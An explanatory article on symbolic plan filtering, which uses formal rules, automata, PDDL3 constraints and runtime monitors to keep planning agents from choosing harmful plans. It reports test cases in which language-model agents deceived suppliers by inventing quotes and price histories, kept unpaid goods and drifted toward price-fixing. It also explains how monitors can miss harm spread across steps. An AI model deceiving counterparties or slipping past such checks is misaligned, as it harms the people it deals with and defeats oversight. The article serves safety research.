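# Symbolic plan filtering: does ruling out classes of plans make an agent safe?

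## What is a plan filter, and what is it supposed to guarantee?

A plan filter is a formal rule that stops a planning agent from considering, choosing or carrying out certain kinds of plan. It might forbid plans that deceive someone, or plans that harm a third party, meaning anyone the plan affects other than the agent and the person it works for. The idea belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, searches for actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. In "symbolic" filtering, the situation, the actions and the rule are stated explicitly, so a program can check mechanically whether a plan breaks the rule.

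### The planning problem

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a planning problem as four parts, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the robot is at the door". A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment. A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the fluents that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the fluents it makes true or false. I is the start state, and G is the goal, the fluents that must be true at the end.

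Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, spell out how an action changes things. If the state s contains all the preconditions of action a, then taking a produces the new state

(s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

which is the old state, minus the facts that the action deletes, plus the facts that it adds. A plan, in the simplest case, is a sequence of actions that starts from I and, by repeated use of this formula, arrives at a state containing everything in G. (Some planners produce branching plans, with different actions for different turns of events.) The fluents and the action descriptions together make up the planner's world model.

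The plan space is the set of plans the planner could in principle produce for the task. It grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten actions to choose from, there are a million six-step sequences. Nobody can rule out the bad ones by hand, so a filter has to be a general test.

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent must obtain 100 parts by Friday. The supplier has them in stock at $50 each. No rival has offered a lower price. Another customer's order for 100 of the same parts is waiting in the supplier's warehouse. Here are three plans that reach the goal:

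| Plan | Actions | What else is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Order 100 parts from stock and pay the list price | The firm is $5,000 poorer |
| B | Tell the supplier, falsely, that a rival has offered less; order at the reduced price | The supplier holds a false belief and has lost money by it |
| C | Log in to the supplier's system and redirect the other customer's order | The other customer has no parts |

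A filter should leave only plan A. Without a filter, nothing makes the planner choose A over the other plans. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) notes that a goal in this formalism fixes only the fluents it mentions, and all the others can take any value. The goal here mentions only parts and Friday. If the planner also favours cheap plans, it ranks B above A, and ranks C above both because C costs the firm nothing.

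In tests, recent language models have carried out plans similar to Plan B. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible by running a vending machine for a simulated year. All three models in the title deceived their suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, did something even closer to Plan B. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it made up competitors' quotes while negotiating.

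A filter adds a fifth element to the planning problem, a set of constraints C. The planner must now find a plan π whose final state satisfies the goal G and whose whole course satisfies C. C can therefore rule out a plan in which the agent lies along the way, even if the lie changes none of the facts that G mentions.

### Where a filter can act

The earliest a filter can act is during the search. Many planners build a plan one action at a time, and a filter can test each action before the planner adds it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed this for a version of Asimov's rule against injuring humans. Once the log-in action fails the test, the planner rules out every plan that contains it and keeps searching until it finds plan A. The third version of PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, can express such rules. Fan and colleagues give the example of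 a rule that no block may ever sit on top of a fragile one, which every valid plan must then satisfy.

Designers can also rewrite the actions before the search starts, so that no sequence of them reaches a forbidden state. Pozanco and colleagues illustrate this with an office workflow in which an application can end up both approved and escalated for review. A planner given this state as its goal returns a plan that submits the application, escalates it, and then approves it directly. One repair is to allow direct approval only for clients marked safe. Another is to delete "escalated" from the effects of the escalation step, which makes the state unreachable but also means that the workflow no longer records escalations. Pozanco and colleagues warn that a local fix may create new flaws elsewhere.

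A filter can instead check the finished plan, running the whole sequence through the world model and returning a verdict. This suits planners that have no place to insert a test while they are planning. Language models are the obvious example because, as Fan and colleagues observe, they write a plan out as text and do not inherently track each state against formal rules.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built a benchmark around a check of this type. In one task, a household robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can reach the goal by putting the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer. The checker counts the actions that meet a danger condition, here placing the knife on the table while a child is near it, and classes a plan as safe only if the count is zero. The best planner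 failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plan was dangerous on more than 28%. Zhang and colleagues used the check to grade plans, but it could also be used to block them. The check is exact because each of the benchmark's 12,279 tasks comes with its danger conditions already written, whereas a purchasing firm would have to write its own.

The last opportunity to filter is at run time, when a runtime monitor checks each action just before the agent carries it out. The monitor can use the actual state of the world, while the other filters rely on a predicted one, so it can catch problems that the planner did not foresee. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent prove each action harmless before taking it, but judged the proofs computationally intractable in a general logic of time. Simpler tests need little computation, but a monitor that examines one action at a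 time can miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless.

A monitor may also act too late. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, compares the situation to that of a surgeon, who should decline an operation if in doubt rather than stop partway through. If a monitor blocks the false quote on Thursday evening, the firm avoids lying but may not have the parts. A designer can use a filter at all three points, with the late ones mostly catching what the early ones miss.

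### Hard constraints and penalties

A softer way to discourage plan B is to penalize it. Suppose the planner scores each plan by the money it saves against the list price, and subtracts $1,000 for any lie. The false quote gets the firm 8% off, or $4 a part. On 100 parts, plan B saves $400 but incurs the $1,000 penalty, so it scores −600. The planner picks plan A, which scores zero.

If the firm orders 1,000 parts, the lie saves $4,000 and the penalty is still $1,000, so plan B wins by 3,000 points. The penalty deters lying only for orders below 250 parts. Raising it to $10,000 moves that threshold to 2,500 parts, but lying still wins on larger orders.

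A hard constraint is a rule that no gain on the goal can outweigh. The planner removes plan B before comparing scores, so the size of the order has no effect on whether plan B is allowed. A penalty larger than any possible gain would have the same effect, provided that someone knows the largest possible gain. That is easy to work out for a goal of 100 parts by Friday, but an open-ended goal such as "save as much as possible" may have no maximum.

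Anthropic's document makes the same distinction. It mostly asks Claude to weigh considerations, but a few hard constraints work as "filters on the space of acceptable actions". Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight of AI even when doing so would stop someone else's attack with biological weapons. These constraints are English sentences addressed to the model, so they are a filter more in intent than in mechanism, but they are meant to apply regardless of the stakes.

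That logic can leave an agent with no plan at all when every plan does some damage. In one of Klassen and colleagues' test problems, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on each square it touches, and animals can no longer enter those squares. An ordinary planner blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A planner that minimised a weighted sum of blocked goals, and could clean up a few squares on the way, still had to block one. A hard constraint against blocking any animal's goal would therefore have ruled out every plan, and the correct output would have been a refusal to drive.

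Weld and Etzioni wanted their safety constraints to override direct orders, so that a software agent told to free up disk space would refuse if the only way were to delete valuable files. They also had a practical reason to prefer constraints to scores. With scores, the agent has to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan.

### False accepts and false rejects

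A filter makes a false accept when it lets through a plan of the forbidden kind, and a false reject when it removes a harmless plan. One badly written rule can produce both. Suppose the firm tries to exclude plan B with the rule "never say that a rival has offered less". If a rival really does offer the parts at $45 next month, the filter will remove a plan to mention the offer, even though doing so would be honest bargaining. But it will accept a plan to send the supplier an invented price history, as Opus 5.5 did in the simulation, because that plan doesn't mention rivals.

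Either error rate means little without the other, because a filter that removes every plan makes no false accepts but also rejects every safe plan. Anthropic points out in Claude's constitution that refusing to act always complies with the hard constraints, but that too much refusal has serious downsides. In announcing the constitution, Anthropic also says that fixed rules make a model's actions easier to predict and test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

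A forbidden list names what the agent may not do and lets everything else pass, while an allowed list names what it may do and blocks everything else. Gaps in a forbidden list therefore cause false accepts, and gaps in an allowed list cause false rejects. If the purchasing agent may only look up stock, order at list price and pay invoices, plan A passes and plans B and C fail, even if nobody had thought of them. The same rule also blocks a polite request for a discount, which is a false reject. Anthropic's hard constraints include a forbidden list of seven items, which the company says does not cover everything Claude should never do.

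### What the guarantee depends on

If a filter had no false accepts, plans B and C would never happen, even if the purchasing agent behind it were indifferent to the supplier and the other customer. The approach is meant to exclude a class of harm by ensuring that the planner never returns a forbidden plan, whether or not it has good values. This covers only the harms that the rule describes, so an agent that cannot lie to its supplier might still place ten orders and cancel nine.

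Even so, the claim is attractive, because models do not seem to behave better automatically as they become more skilled. Across 18 open-source models, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose strongly with model size, while the share on which it avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger on 71% to 81% of tasks, which is better but still well short of every task. A model can also know a rule and fail to follow it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway.

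The usual way to make an agent safe is to test it and correct what goes wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot give high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. Their example is ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They propose systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof. A verifier shows that the system satisfies a safety specification, which is the formal statement of the rule, with respect to a world model. They are explicit that the guarantee is relative to both, so if the specification or the world model is wrong, the system can cause harm even when the proof is valid.

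A plan filter first needs a rule that covers the harm people meant to prevent. The rule "Never log in to another firm's system" rules out plan C, but it still allows a plan in which the agent phones the warehouse, poses as the other customer and changes the delivery address.

The world model has to correctly represent the facts that the rule is about. If the purchasing agent's model has no fluent for the other customer's order, it records only that redirecting the order gets the firm its parts, and no rule written in that vocabulary can forbid the plan because of the customer's loss. Klassen and colleagues point out that, in planning generally, the symbols chosen for a task may be unable to represent its side effects. Weld and Etzioni's method assumed complete and correct knowledge of the start state, an agent that is the only cause of change, and actions with fully predictable effects, none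 of which holds for a real supplier. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys how errors in a model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions, and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

Even a perfect verifier that checks only the plan cannot guarantee how the agent will behave when carrying out that plan. Plan A, for example, includes the step "send the order". If a language model writes the email, it chooses the words after the filter has run, and it may invent a cheaper offer from a rival.

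## How does a planner keep forbidden plans out of its search?

A planner tries far more actions than it keeps, so a filter that works during the search needs a test fast enough to run on each one. Weld and Etzioni designed their test for rules of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a sentence that the agent must not make false. For their disk-clearing software agent, C is "file f is on the backup tape or still on the disk". Here f stands for any file, so one rule protects all files.

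To define the rule exactly, let W₀ describe the start state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds at every step j, for every choice θ of objects to fill in C's variables:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and Cθ is C with particular objects filled in, such as "paper.tex is on the backup tape or still on the disk". If that sentence was true at the start, it must still be true after every action.

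The comparison with the start state makes the agent responsible only for what it changes. Suppose C is "file f is closed to other readers" and one file is already open. The agent need not close that file, but it must not open others. Dont-disturb rules can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. "File f is compressed" and "file f is not compressed" cannot both be true, but as dont-disturb rules they are compatible and together require the agent to leave every file as it found it. Weld and Etzioni contrast this with rules that require a sentence to be true over some period, for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules is consistent. Consistency here means only that some plan obeys all the rules, and that plan may be the empty one, which frees no disk space.

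### Testing an action before adding it

Weld and Etzioni's planner starts from the goal and adds actions that achieve whatever is still missing. Before it adds an action, it computes violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each rule C. This is the condition under which E would make C false. For example, if E makes P false and C is "P or Q", the condition is "Q is false".

Suppose the planner tries the command that deletes paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer on the disk, and the violation condition is "paper.tex is not on the tape". The planner then has four possible responses:

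- Disavow the effect, if it was already true in the start state. This fails, because paper.tex was on the disk at the start.
- Confront the effect, if it occurs only under some condition S, by adding "S is false" as a new subgoal. This fails too, because the command deletes the file unconditionally.
- Evade the violation, by making sure that its condition is false once the action has run. The planner adds the subgoal "paper.tex is on the tape" and finds an action that archives the file first.
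- Refuse the action, and look for another way to free up space.

The filter can repair a plan as well as reject it. For example, archiving the file before deleting it reaches the goal and breaks no rule.

Each test is fast, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of elementary statements in the rule. But if the planner adds "delete some file" before choosing which file, the test may report a conflict that the eventual choice would have avoided. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss a harmless one. Weld and Etzioni believed that preventing these false conflicts would take exponential time in the worst case.

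Some rules matter only at the end. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again afterwards. For these cases Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which looks only at the final state Wₙ and gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Dont-disturb ranks above the goal and restore ranks below it, so the agent obeys an order even if doing so leaves a file uncompressed. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it cannot achieve. It can therefore commit to an action that leaves a permanent mess even though a tidier one was available.

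Both definitions assume full knowledge and a static world, and they can give wrong answers when either assumption fails. For the purchasing agent, the rule dont-disturb("the other customer's order is in the warehouse") removes plan C. If the supplier's own staff ship that order on Wednesday, the sentence becomes false, and a comparison with the start state would wrongly attribute the change to the agent. Missing knowledge causes the opposite error. If the planner does not know whether a file exists, W₀ does not entail that the file is on the tape or the disk, so the condition does not apply and the rule allows the agent to wipe the folder where the file might be. Weld and Etzioni left weakening both assumptions as an open problem.

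### Turning a rule about order into an automaton

A dont-disturb rule compares each state with the start and takes no account of what happened in between. "Never access a system without its owner's permission" is about order, since the same login is acceptable after the owner agrees and forbidden before. Planners usually express such rules in a temporal logic that describes the whole trace, the sequence of states that a plan produces. With "login" for "the agent is logged in to the supplier's system" and "permission" for "the supplier has allowed access", the rule is

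(¬login U permission) ∨ G ¬login

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the operators exactly for traces that end. "a U b" (a until b) is true if b holds now or at some later point, and a holds at every point before that. "G a" is true if a holds from now to the end. The formula therefore accepts a trace if permission comes before any login or if there is no login. The second half is necessary because "until" alone would require permission to arrive eventually, so plan A, which never touches the supplier's system, would break the rule by failing to ask.

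A program can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of positions that moves between them as it reads the trace one state at a time. This one needs three positions:

| Position | Meaning | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No permission and no login so far | To "cleared" if permission is true; to "broken" if login is true without it; otherwise stay |
| Cleared | Permission came first | Stay |
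| Broken | Login came first | Stay |

The automaton accepts a finished trace if it ends in "waiting" or "cleared". "Broken" is a rejecting position with no way out.

The planner runs this automaton alongside its search. At the start of the purchasing task, the automaton is in "waiting". The planner tries plan C's first step, the login, and the world model predicts a state with a login and no permission, so the automaton moves to "broken". No later action can change that, so the planner abandons the branch. With ten possible actions at each of the five remaining steps, the planner avoids generating 100,000 sequences.

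A plan that first obtains the supplier's permission passes, even if the agent then redirects the other customer's order.

The "cleared" position is also permanent, which is wrong for permission that the supplier can withdraw. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, work with formulas that look backwards along the trace. Their operator S, "since", fits this case:

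H (login → (¬revoked S granted))

H means "at every point so far". The formula requires that whenever the agent is logged in, the supplier has granted access and not revoked it since. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger must pay a new fare before every bus ride, and a designer could require new permission for every session in the same way.

Backward-looking rules also have a computational advantage. A planner can evaluate them on the history it has already built if it stores the truth values of a few parts of the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues translate these rules into ordinary planning with only polynomial growth in size, whereas a forward-looking formula can in the worst case produce an automaton doubly exponential in the formula's length. The permission rule is far from that worst case, but a designer who writes long, nested rules may run into it.

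### Building the automaton into the actions

Many systems use a compiler to rewrite the planning problem so that any ordinary planner obeys the rule without being modified. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) does this for robot arms, with rules such as "do not move the red block until the white block is in place".

Their compiler adds a fluent for each position of the automaton. The automaton reads the state after an action, but the planner has to evaluate the rule from the state before it, so the compiler uses a standard technique called regression. A fact p is true after action a exactly when

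a adds p, or p was already true and a does not delete it

The compiler applies this to each condition in the automaton to work out in advance which move each action will cause. It then attaches that move to the action as an extra effect.

The compiler also adds one fluent called Valid. It is true at the start, the new goal requires it, and no action can make it true again. An action that sends any automaton to its rejecting position deletes Valid. The planner can still try plan C's login, but it can then no longer reach the goal. Standard planners estimate the distance to the goal while ignoring deletions. Once Valid is false, even this optimistic estimate is infinite, so they discard the branch.

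The login can also be made impossible through its preconditions. Zaman and Neary tested that version and found that it allows exactly the same plans but takes much more computation, because the planning software they used splits an action into a separate copy for each combination of ways to satisfy its preconditions. With m rules and up to d alternatives in each, this can produce dᵐ copies, or 59,049 for ten rules with three alternatives each. In two of three robot environments, the precondition version ran out of time after a few rules, and in the third it ran out of memory. The version with Valid took 30 to 80 milliseconds to compile each extra rule.

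### Why every returned plan obeys the rule

If the test is correct, every plan the planner returns satisfies the rule in the world model. Zaman and Neary's construction allows a short proof of this by induction on the number of actions. The induction shows that, after each action, Valid is true exactly when no automaton has reached its rejecting position, and that while Valid is true, the added fluents correctly record each automaton's position.

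The compiler makes the claim true at the start by having each automaton read the start state. If the claim is true after i actions, it is also true after i + 1. The conditions for leaving each automaton position cover every possible state and never overlap, so the next state triggers exactly one move. Regression identifies that move correctly, and the action's extra effects either carry it out or delete Valid. When the plan ends, the goal requires Valid to be true and every automaton to be in an accepting position. Since each automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula, the plan satisfies every rule.

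Conversely, a plan that obeys the rules never enters a rejecting position, so it keeps Valid and still reaches the goal in the rewritten problem. The filter therefore has no false accepts or false rejects relative to the formal rule, which is a stronger result than Weld and Etzioni had for their faster test.

Every step of the proof relies on the action descriptions. If the world model lists the login as "fetch stock data" and omits that it opens a session, the proof will still succeed and the agent will log in.

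### PDDL3 constraints

Few designers want to write temporal logic by hand. PDDL3, the third version of PDDL, offers ready-made patterns instead. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) counts ten kinds, introduced for a planning competition in 2006. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, deal with the five that involve no numbers:

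| Constraint | What it requires | A purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | The other customer's order is in the warehouse |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The firm has an open order, so the agent cannot order, cancel and order again |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | Login requires earlier permission |
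| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | A manager has approved the purchase |
| sometime-after φ ψ | If φ is true, ψ is true then or later | If goods have arrived, the agent pays for them |

Bonassi and colleagues split these into two groups. If a plan violates one of the first three, no later action can fix it, so the planner can prune the plan immediately. The last two are duties that the agent may still fulfil, so the planner can only check for violations at the end of the plan.

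The difference matters when the agent carries out the plan. If something interrupts the purchasing agent halfway, the agent still won't have logged in without permission, because that rule held for every part of the plan. But it may have received the goods without yet paying for them.

Compiling "sometime-before" takes only one bit of memory. Bonassi and colleagues' compiler, TCORE, adds a fluent that records whether permission has ever been true. Any action that makes permission true also sets this fluent, which becomes a precondition of the login. TCORE puts its checks in preconditions, which failed for Zaman and Neary, but it first replaces each general action with all its concrete versions, such as "log in to the supplier's system". Most rules don't affect most concrete actions, so few preconditions get longer.

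Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. An ordinary planner working on TCORE's output solved 311. Of two compilers based on general temporal logic, one solved 235 and the other 19. OPTIC, the best of the planners with built-in support for PDDL3, solved 228. It was generally faster on the tasks it could solve because it spent no time compiling. TCORE did badly in one domain because listing all the concrete actions was often too much work. It solved 22 of the 98 tasks there, while the better temporal-logic compiler solved 58.

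In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) removed that step. Their two compilers produced problems with seven or eight actions on average, against about 21,000 for TCORE, but the number of tasks solved changed surprisingly little. Of 280 new tasks, 246 and 238 were solved with the two compilers and 245 with TCORE. Only 158 were solved with an older compiler based on automata, although 80 of the tasks used a feature it did not support. TCORE still performed best on tasks with hundreds of rules at once.

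The two new compilers also differ in when they check for violations. One uses regression to predict a violation before the planner adds an action. The other checks after the action is added and blocks any further action if there was a violation, so it needs an extra final action to check the last state. The early check made the planner faster on 161 of the 234 tasks that both methods solved, but the late check used simpler formulas and solved more tasks overall. A late check during search wastes some effort but does no harm because the agent has not yet acted, whereas a runtime monitor that worked the same way would raise the alarm only after the login had happened.

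### Seeing a violation coming

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study the simplest kind of rule, a condition that must never be true during the plan. The obvious method, discarding each state in which the condition is true, can waste a lot of time because the planner may keep extending a plan that can no longer reach the goal without breaking the rule.

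Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved the 100 parts in stock, and its planner simulates releasing them to renegotiate the price. In the world model, the released parts go to another buyer. This breaks no rule, but the only parts the agent can then get by Friday are in the other customer's order, so every plan that reaches the goal from there passes through a forbidden state. A planner that only discards forbidden states may try thousands of different sequences of emails and suppliers before it gives up.

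Steinmetz and colleagues detect these situations by constructing traps. A trap is a set of states in which every goal state is forbidden and every action leading out of the set starts or ends in a forbidden state. Once a plan enters a trap, it cannot reach the goal without breaking the rule. One way to find traps is to start with all combinations of, for example, two facts and repeatedly remove those that fail either condition. Another is to learn from dead ends during the search. When the planner reaches one, it identifies which facts were responsible and rejects later states that share them.

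A second approach merges similar states into blocks and searches over the blocks instead of the individual states. If every route from a block to the goal passes through a block made up entirely of forbidden states, then no state in the first block can reach the goal without entering a forbidden state. This inference is valid because merging states can add routes that don't exist in the original problem but never removes a real one.

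On 573 tasks where the planner needed any acceptable plan, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Adding the rule to every action's preconditions | 43 |
| Compiling the rule through an automaton | 93 |
| Defining the rule as a derived fact | 152 |
| Discarding forbidden states | 271 |
| Discarding them and also predicting violations with traps | 279 |

Compilation did much worse here than in Bonassi and colleagues' tests. Many of the rules were long lists of forbidden combinations, which expanded enormously when the software rewrote them in its standard form. Whether a method is practical can therefore depend on the structure of the rules.

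Prediction adds only eight tasks to the total, and in three of the domains there was nothing to predict because every hopeless state was already forbidden. It helps more when no acceptable plan exists. Of 290 such tasks, the planner proved 83 impossible by discarding forbidden states alone, and 139 with the best trap method. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because Steinmetz and colleagues designed most of these tasks to make the avoid condition matter.

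### What pruning costs

Removing plans can make a search faster or slower. Weld and Etzioni note that each rejection leaves the planner fewer options, but that the remaining solutions may take many more steps to reach. If the supplier's stock is two clicks away behind a forbidden login, the permitted route might take a dozen steps through emails, approvals and invoices, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Their planner might never halt, because it can keep extending plans that never become acceptable.

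The planner also loses solutions. The filter is meant to remove some of them, such as the lie that would have saved the firm $400. Others are lost because a cautious test rejects them, or because time runs out before the planner finds the permitted plan.

When no permitted plan exists, the planner should refuse, but proving that none exists can take longer than finding a plan. Even the best method in Steinmetz and colleagues' experiments ran out of memory or reached the half-hour time limit on 151 of the 290 impossible tasks. In practice, then, a planner will often refuse because it timed out, without having proved that no permitted plan exists. The safety guarantee still holds, because the planner has returned nothing that breaks the rule. But the firm does not learn whether its rules make the order impossible or the planner needed more time.

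Refusals become more common when actions have uncertain effects. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extends a planner for factory robots that computes a policy (a choice of action for every possible state). Each action has one intended outcome and may have others that the designer lists. The planner relies on the intended outcome to make progress, but selects an action only if every listed outcome is safe.

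In one example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are dangerous, and it may drift diagonally when it tries to move right. Moving right from the starting cell is safe, because even a diagonal drift leaves the robot inside the border. From either of the cells it might drift into, another move right could carry it into a dangerous cell, so the planner rules that move out. Many cells have no safe action. Since the planner has to cover every state, it returns no policy for the grid unless the designer adds assumptions that exclude those cells.

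## How can "do not harm third parties" be written as a rule?

A planner can only enforce rules about fluents and actions, so a designer has to define "harm" in those terms. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turn six ethical principles into tests on a whole plan. The tests give different results even in simple cases.

All six rely on a utility function u, which assigns a negative number to each morally bad action or fact, zero to each neutral one, and a positive number to each good one. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that are true in it. The planning problem also includes events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a trolley rolling down its track.

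### Six tests for a plan

In this table, sₙ is the plan's final state.

| Test | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan |
| Utilitarian | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ the agent could have reached |
| Do-no-harm | Every bad fact in sₙ would still be true at the end if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination |
| Asimovian | For every bad fact in sₙ, no other plan would have avoided it |
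| No instrumental harm | No bad fact in sₙ is a means to the goal |
| Double effect | The plan passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and u(sₙ) > 0 |

The do-no-harm test replays the plan without some of its actions, skipping any later action that depended on a missing one. The instrumental-harm test keeps all the actions but erases the bad fact from the effects of some of them. If the plan then fails to reach its goal, the bad fact was a means to that goal.

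Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two thought experiments. In the classical trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it kills one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The survival of the five has a utility of 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one has a utility of 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is neutral, but pushing the man has a utility of −1. In both cases, the final state has a utility of 4 if the bystander acts and −4 if he does nothing.

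Plan C, in which the purchasing agent takes another customer's order, has two actions: log in to the supplier's system and redirect the order. Suppose the designer gives a utility of 2 to "the firm has the parts", −1 to "the other customer has no parts", and zero to everything else, including both actions. The results are:

| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Passes | Fails | Passes |
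| Utilitarian | Passes | Passes | Fails, because plan A leaves a better state |
| Do-no-harm | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Asimovian | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No instrumental harm | Passes | Fails | Depends on the action description |
| Double effect | Passes | Fails | Depends on the action description |

Plan C passes the deontological test only because the designer did not mark the login as bad, and it fails the utilitarian test only because plan A is available. If the supplier's own stock had sold out, plan C would lead to a state worth 1 and doing nothing to a state worth 0, so plan C would pass the utilitarian test and doing nothing would fail it.

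Whether plan C passes the instrumental-harm test depends on how the world model describes the redirection, a detail that a designer might settle without much thought. If the model describes it as one action that both gives the firm the parts and takes them from the other customer, erasing the customer's loss leaves the firm's gain in place, so the loss counts as a side effect and plan C passes. If the model instead has the agent cancel the customer's order and then claim the parts this frees up, erasing the cancellation makes the claim impossible, so the loss counts as a means to the goal and plan C fails. With the one-action description, plan C also meets all five conditions of double effect, the most elaborate of the six tests.

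Do-no-harm gives the same answer under both descriptions, because skipping the agent's actions leaves the customer with its parts. It also always permits doing nothing. The Asimovian test can rule out doing nothing because, like Asimov's law, it forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. In both trolley problems it rejects every option, including doing nothing. It would also reject plan A if any customer in the world model had a late order that the agent could have fixed.

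Do-no-harm counts only harm that remains when the plan ends. An agent that takes the customer's parts on Monday and replaces them on Thursday satisfies it, although Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule would forbid the plan. Do-no-harm can also forbid a plan that dont-disturb allows. Suppose the supplier has already cancelled the customer's order by mistake, and the agent reinstates it and then cancels it again. Dont-disturb allows this because nothing has changed compared with the start, but do-no-harm rejects it because skipping the second cancellation would have left the customer with its parts. For designers who want temporary harm to count, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

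### The cost of testing a plan

The deontological test takes little computation. A program reads through the plan once and looks up the utility of each action, so the planner can test each action during the search.

Checking do-no-harm takes much more computation because the program may have to try every combination of skipped actions. Skipping actions one at a time can miss harm. Suppose the agent redirects the order through the website and also by email, and either message would have worked alone. If only one message is skipped, the customer still doesn't get the parts, so this test would wrongly pass the plan. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for plan C and 1,048,576 for a plan with 20 actions.

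Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan passes is co-NP-complete. If a plan fails, this can be proved briefly by giving a set of actions whose omission avoids the harm. But no known method can always establish quickly that no such set exists. Their proof encodes 3SAT as a plan. 3SAT is a standard hard puzzle that asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses. Each variable has an action that makes it true, and skipping that action leaves it false. Later actions check the clauses, and one of them removes a bad fact if all the clauses are satisfied. The last action brings the bad fact back. To avoid the harm, the agent must skip the last action and choose which variable actions to skip so that every clause is satisfied, which amounts to solving the puzzle.

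The instrumental-harm test is co-NP-complete for a similar reason: the program has to try different sets of erased effects. Double effect includes that test and is equally hard. The Asimovian and utilitarian tests are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as planning. To check a plan against the Asimovian rule, a program must run a planner for each bad fact in the final state to see whether any sequence of actions would have avoided it.

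In the worst case, checking 1,000 plans of 20 actions each against do-no-harm would take about a billion replays. A program can stop early when it finds a combination that avoids the harm, but it can't stop early on a plan that passes. The planner also can't safely use do-no-harm to discard a half-built plan, because a later action might undo the damage. The test is therefore better suited to a final check on a few short plans than to a search through thousands.

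### Side effects on other agents

Lindner and colleagues' tests need someone to label the bad facts in advance. Klassen and colleagues, who devised the problem of the oil-leaking truck, ask what a planner can do without those labels. They first define a fluent side effect as any fluent that the plan changes although the goal does not specify that change. A cautious planner can then choose the plan with the fewest such changes.

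Counting changes is a poor measure of harm. Plan A changes at least two fluents besides the goal, since the firm's $5,000 and the supplier's stock are both gone. If the agent logs out afterwards, plan C may change only one, the other customer's order. A planner that minimised changes would then choose plan C.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also look at how a plan affects other agents' options. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could reach a goal before the plan but not afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the agent's own way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way exists.

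In the purchasing example, plan C leaves the supplier's own 100 parts in stock, so the other customer could still buy them by Friday. If the world model allows that purchase, plan C has no goal side effect on the customer under these definitions. It does have a policy side effect, because the customer was planning only to wait for its delivery. Plan A is an honest purchase, but it empties the stock, so it has a goal side effect on anyone else who wanted those parts and had no other source.

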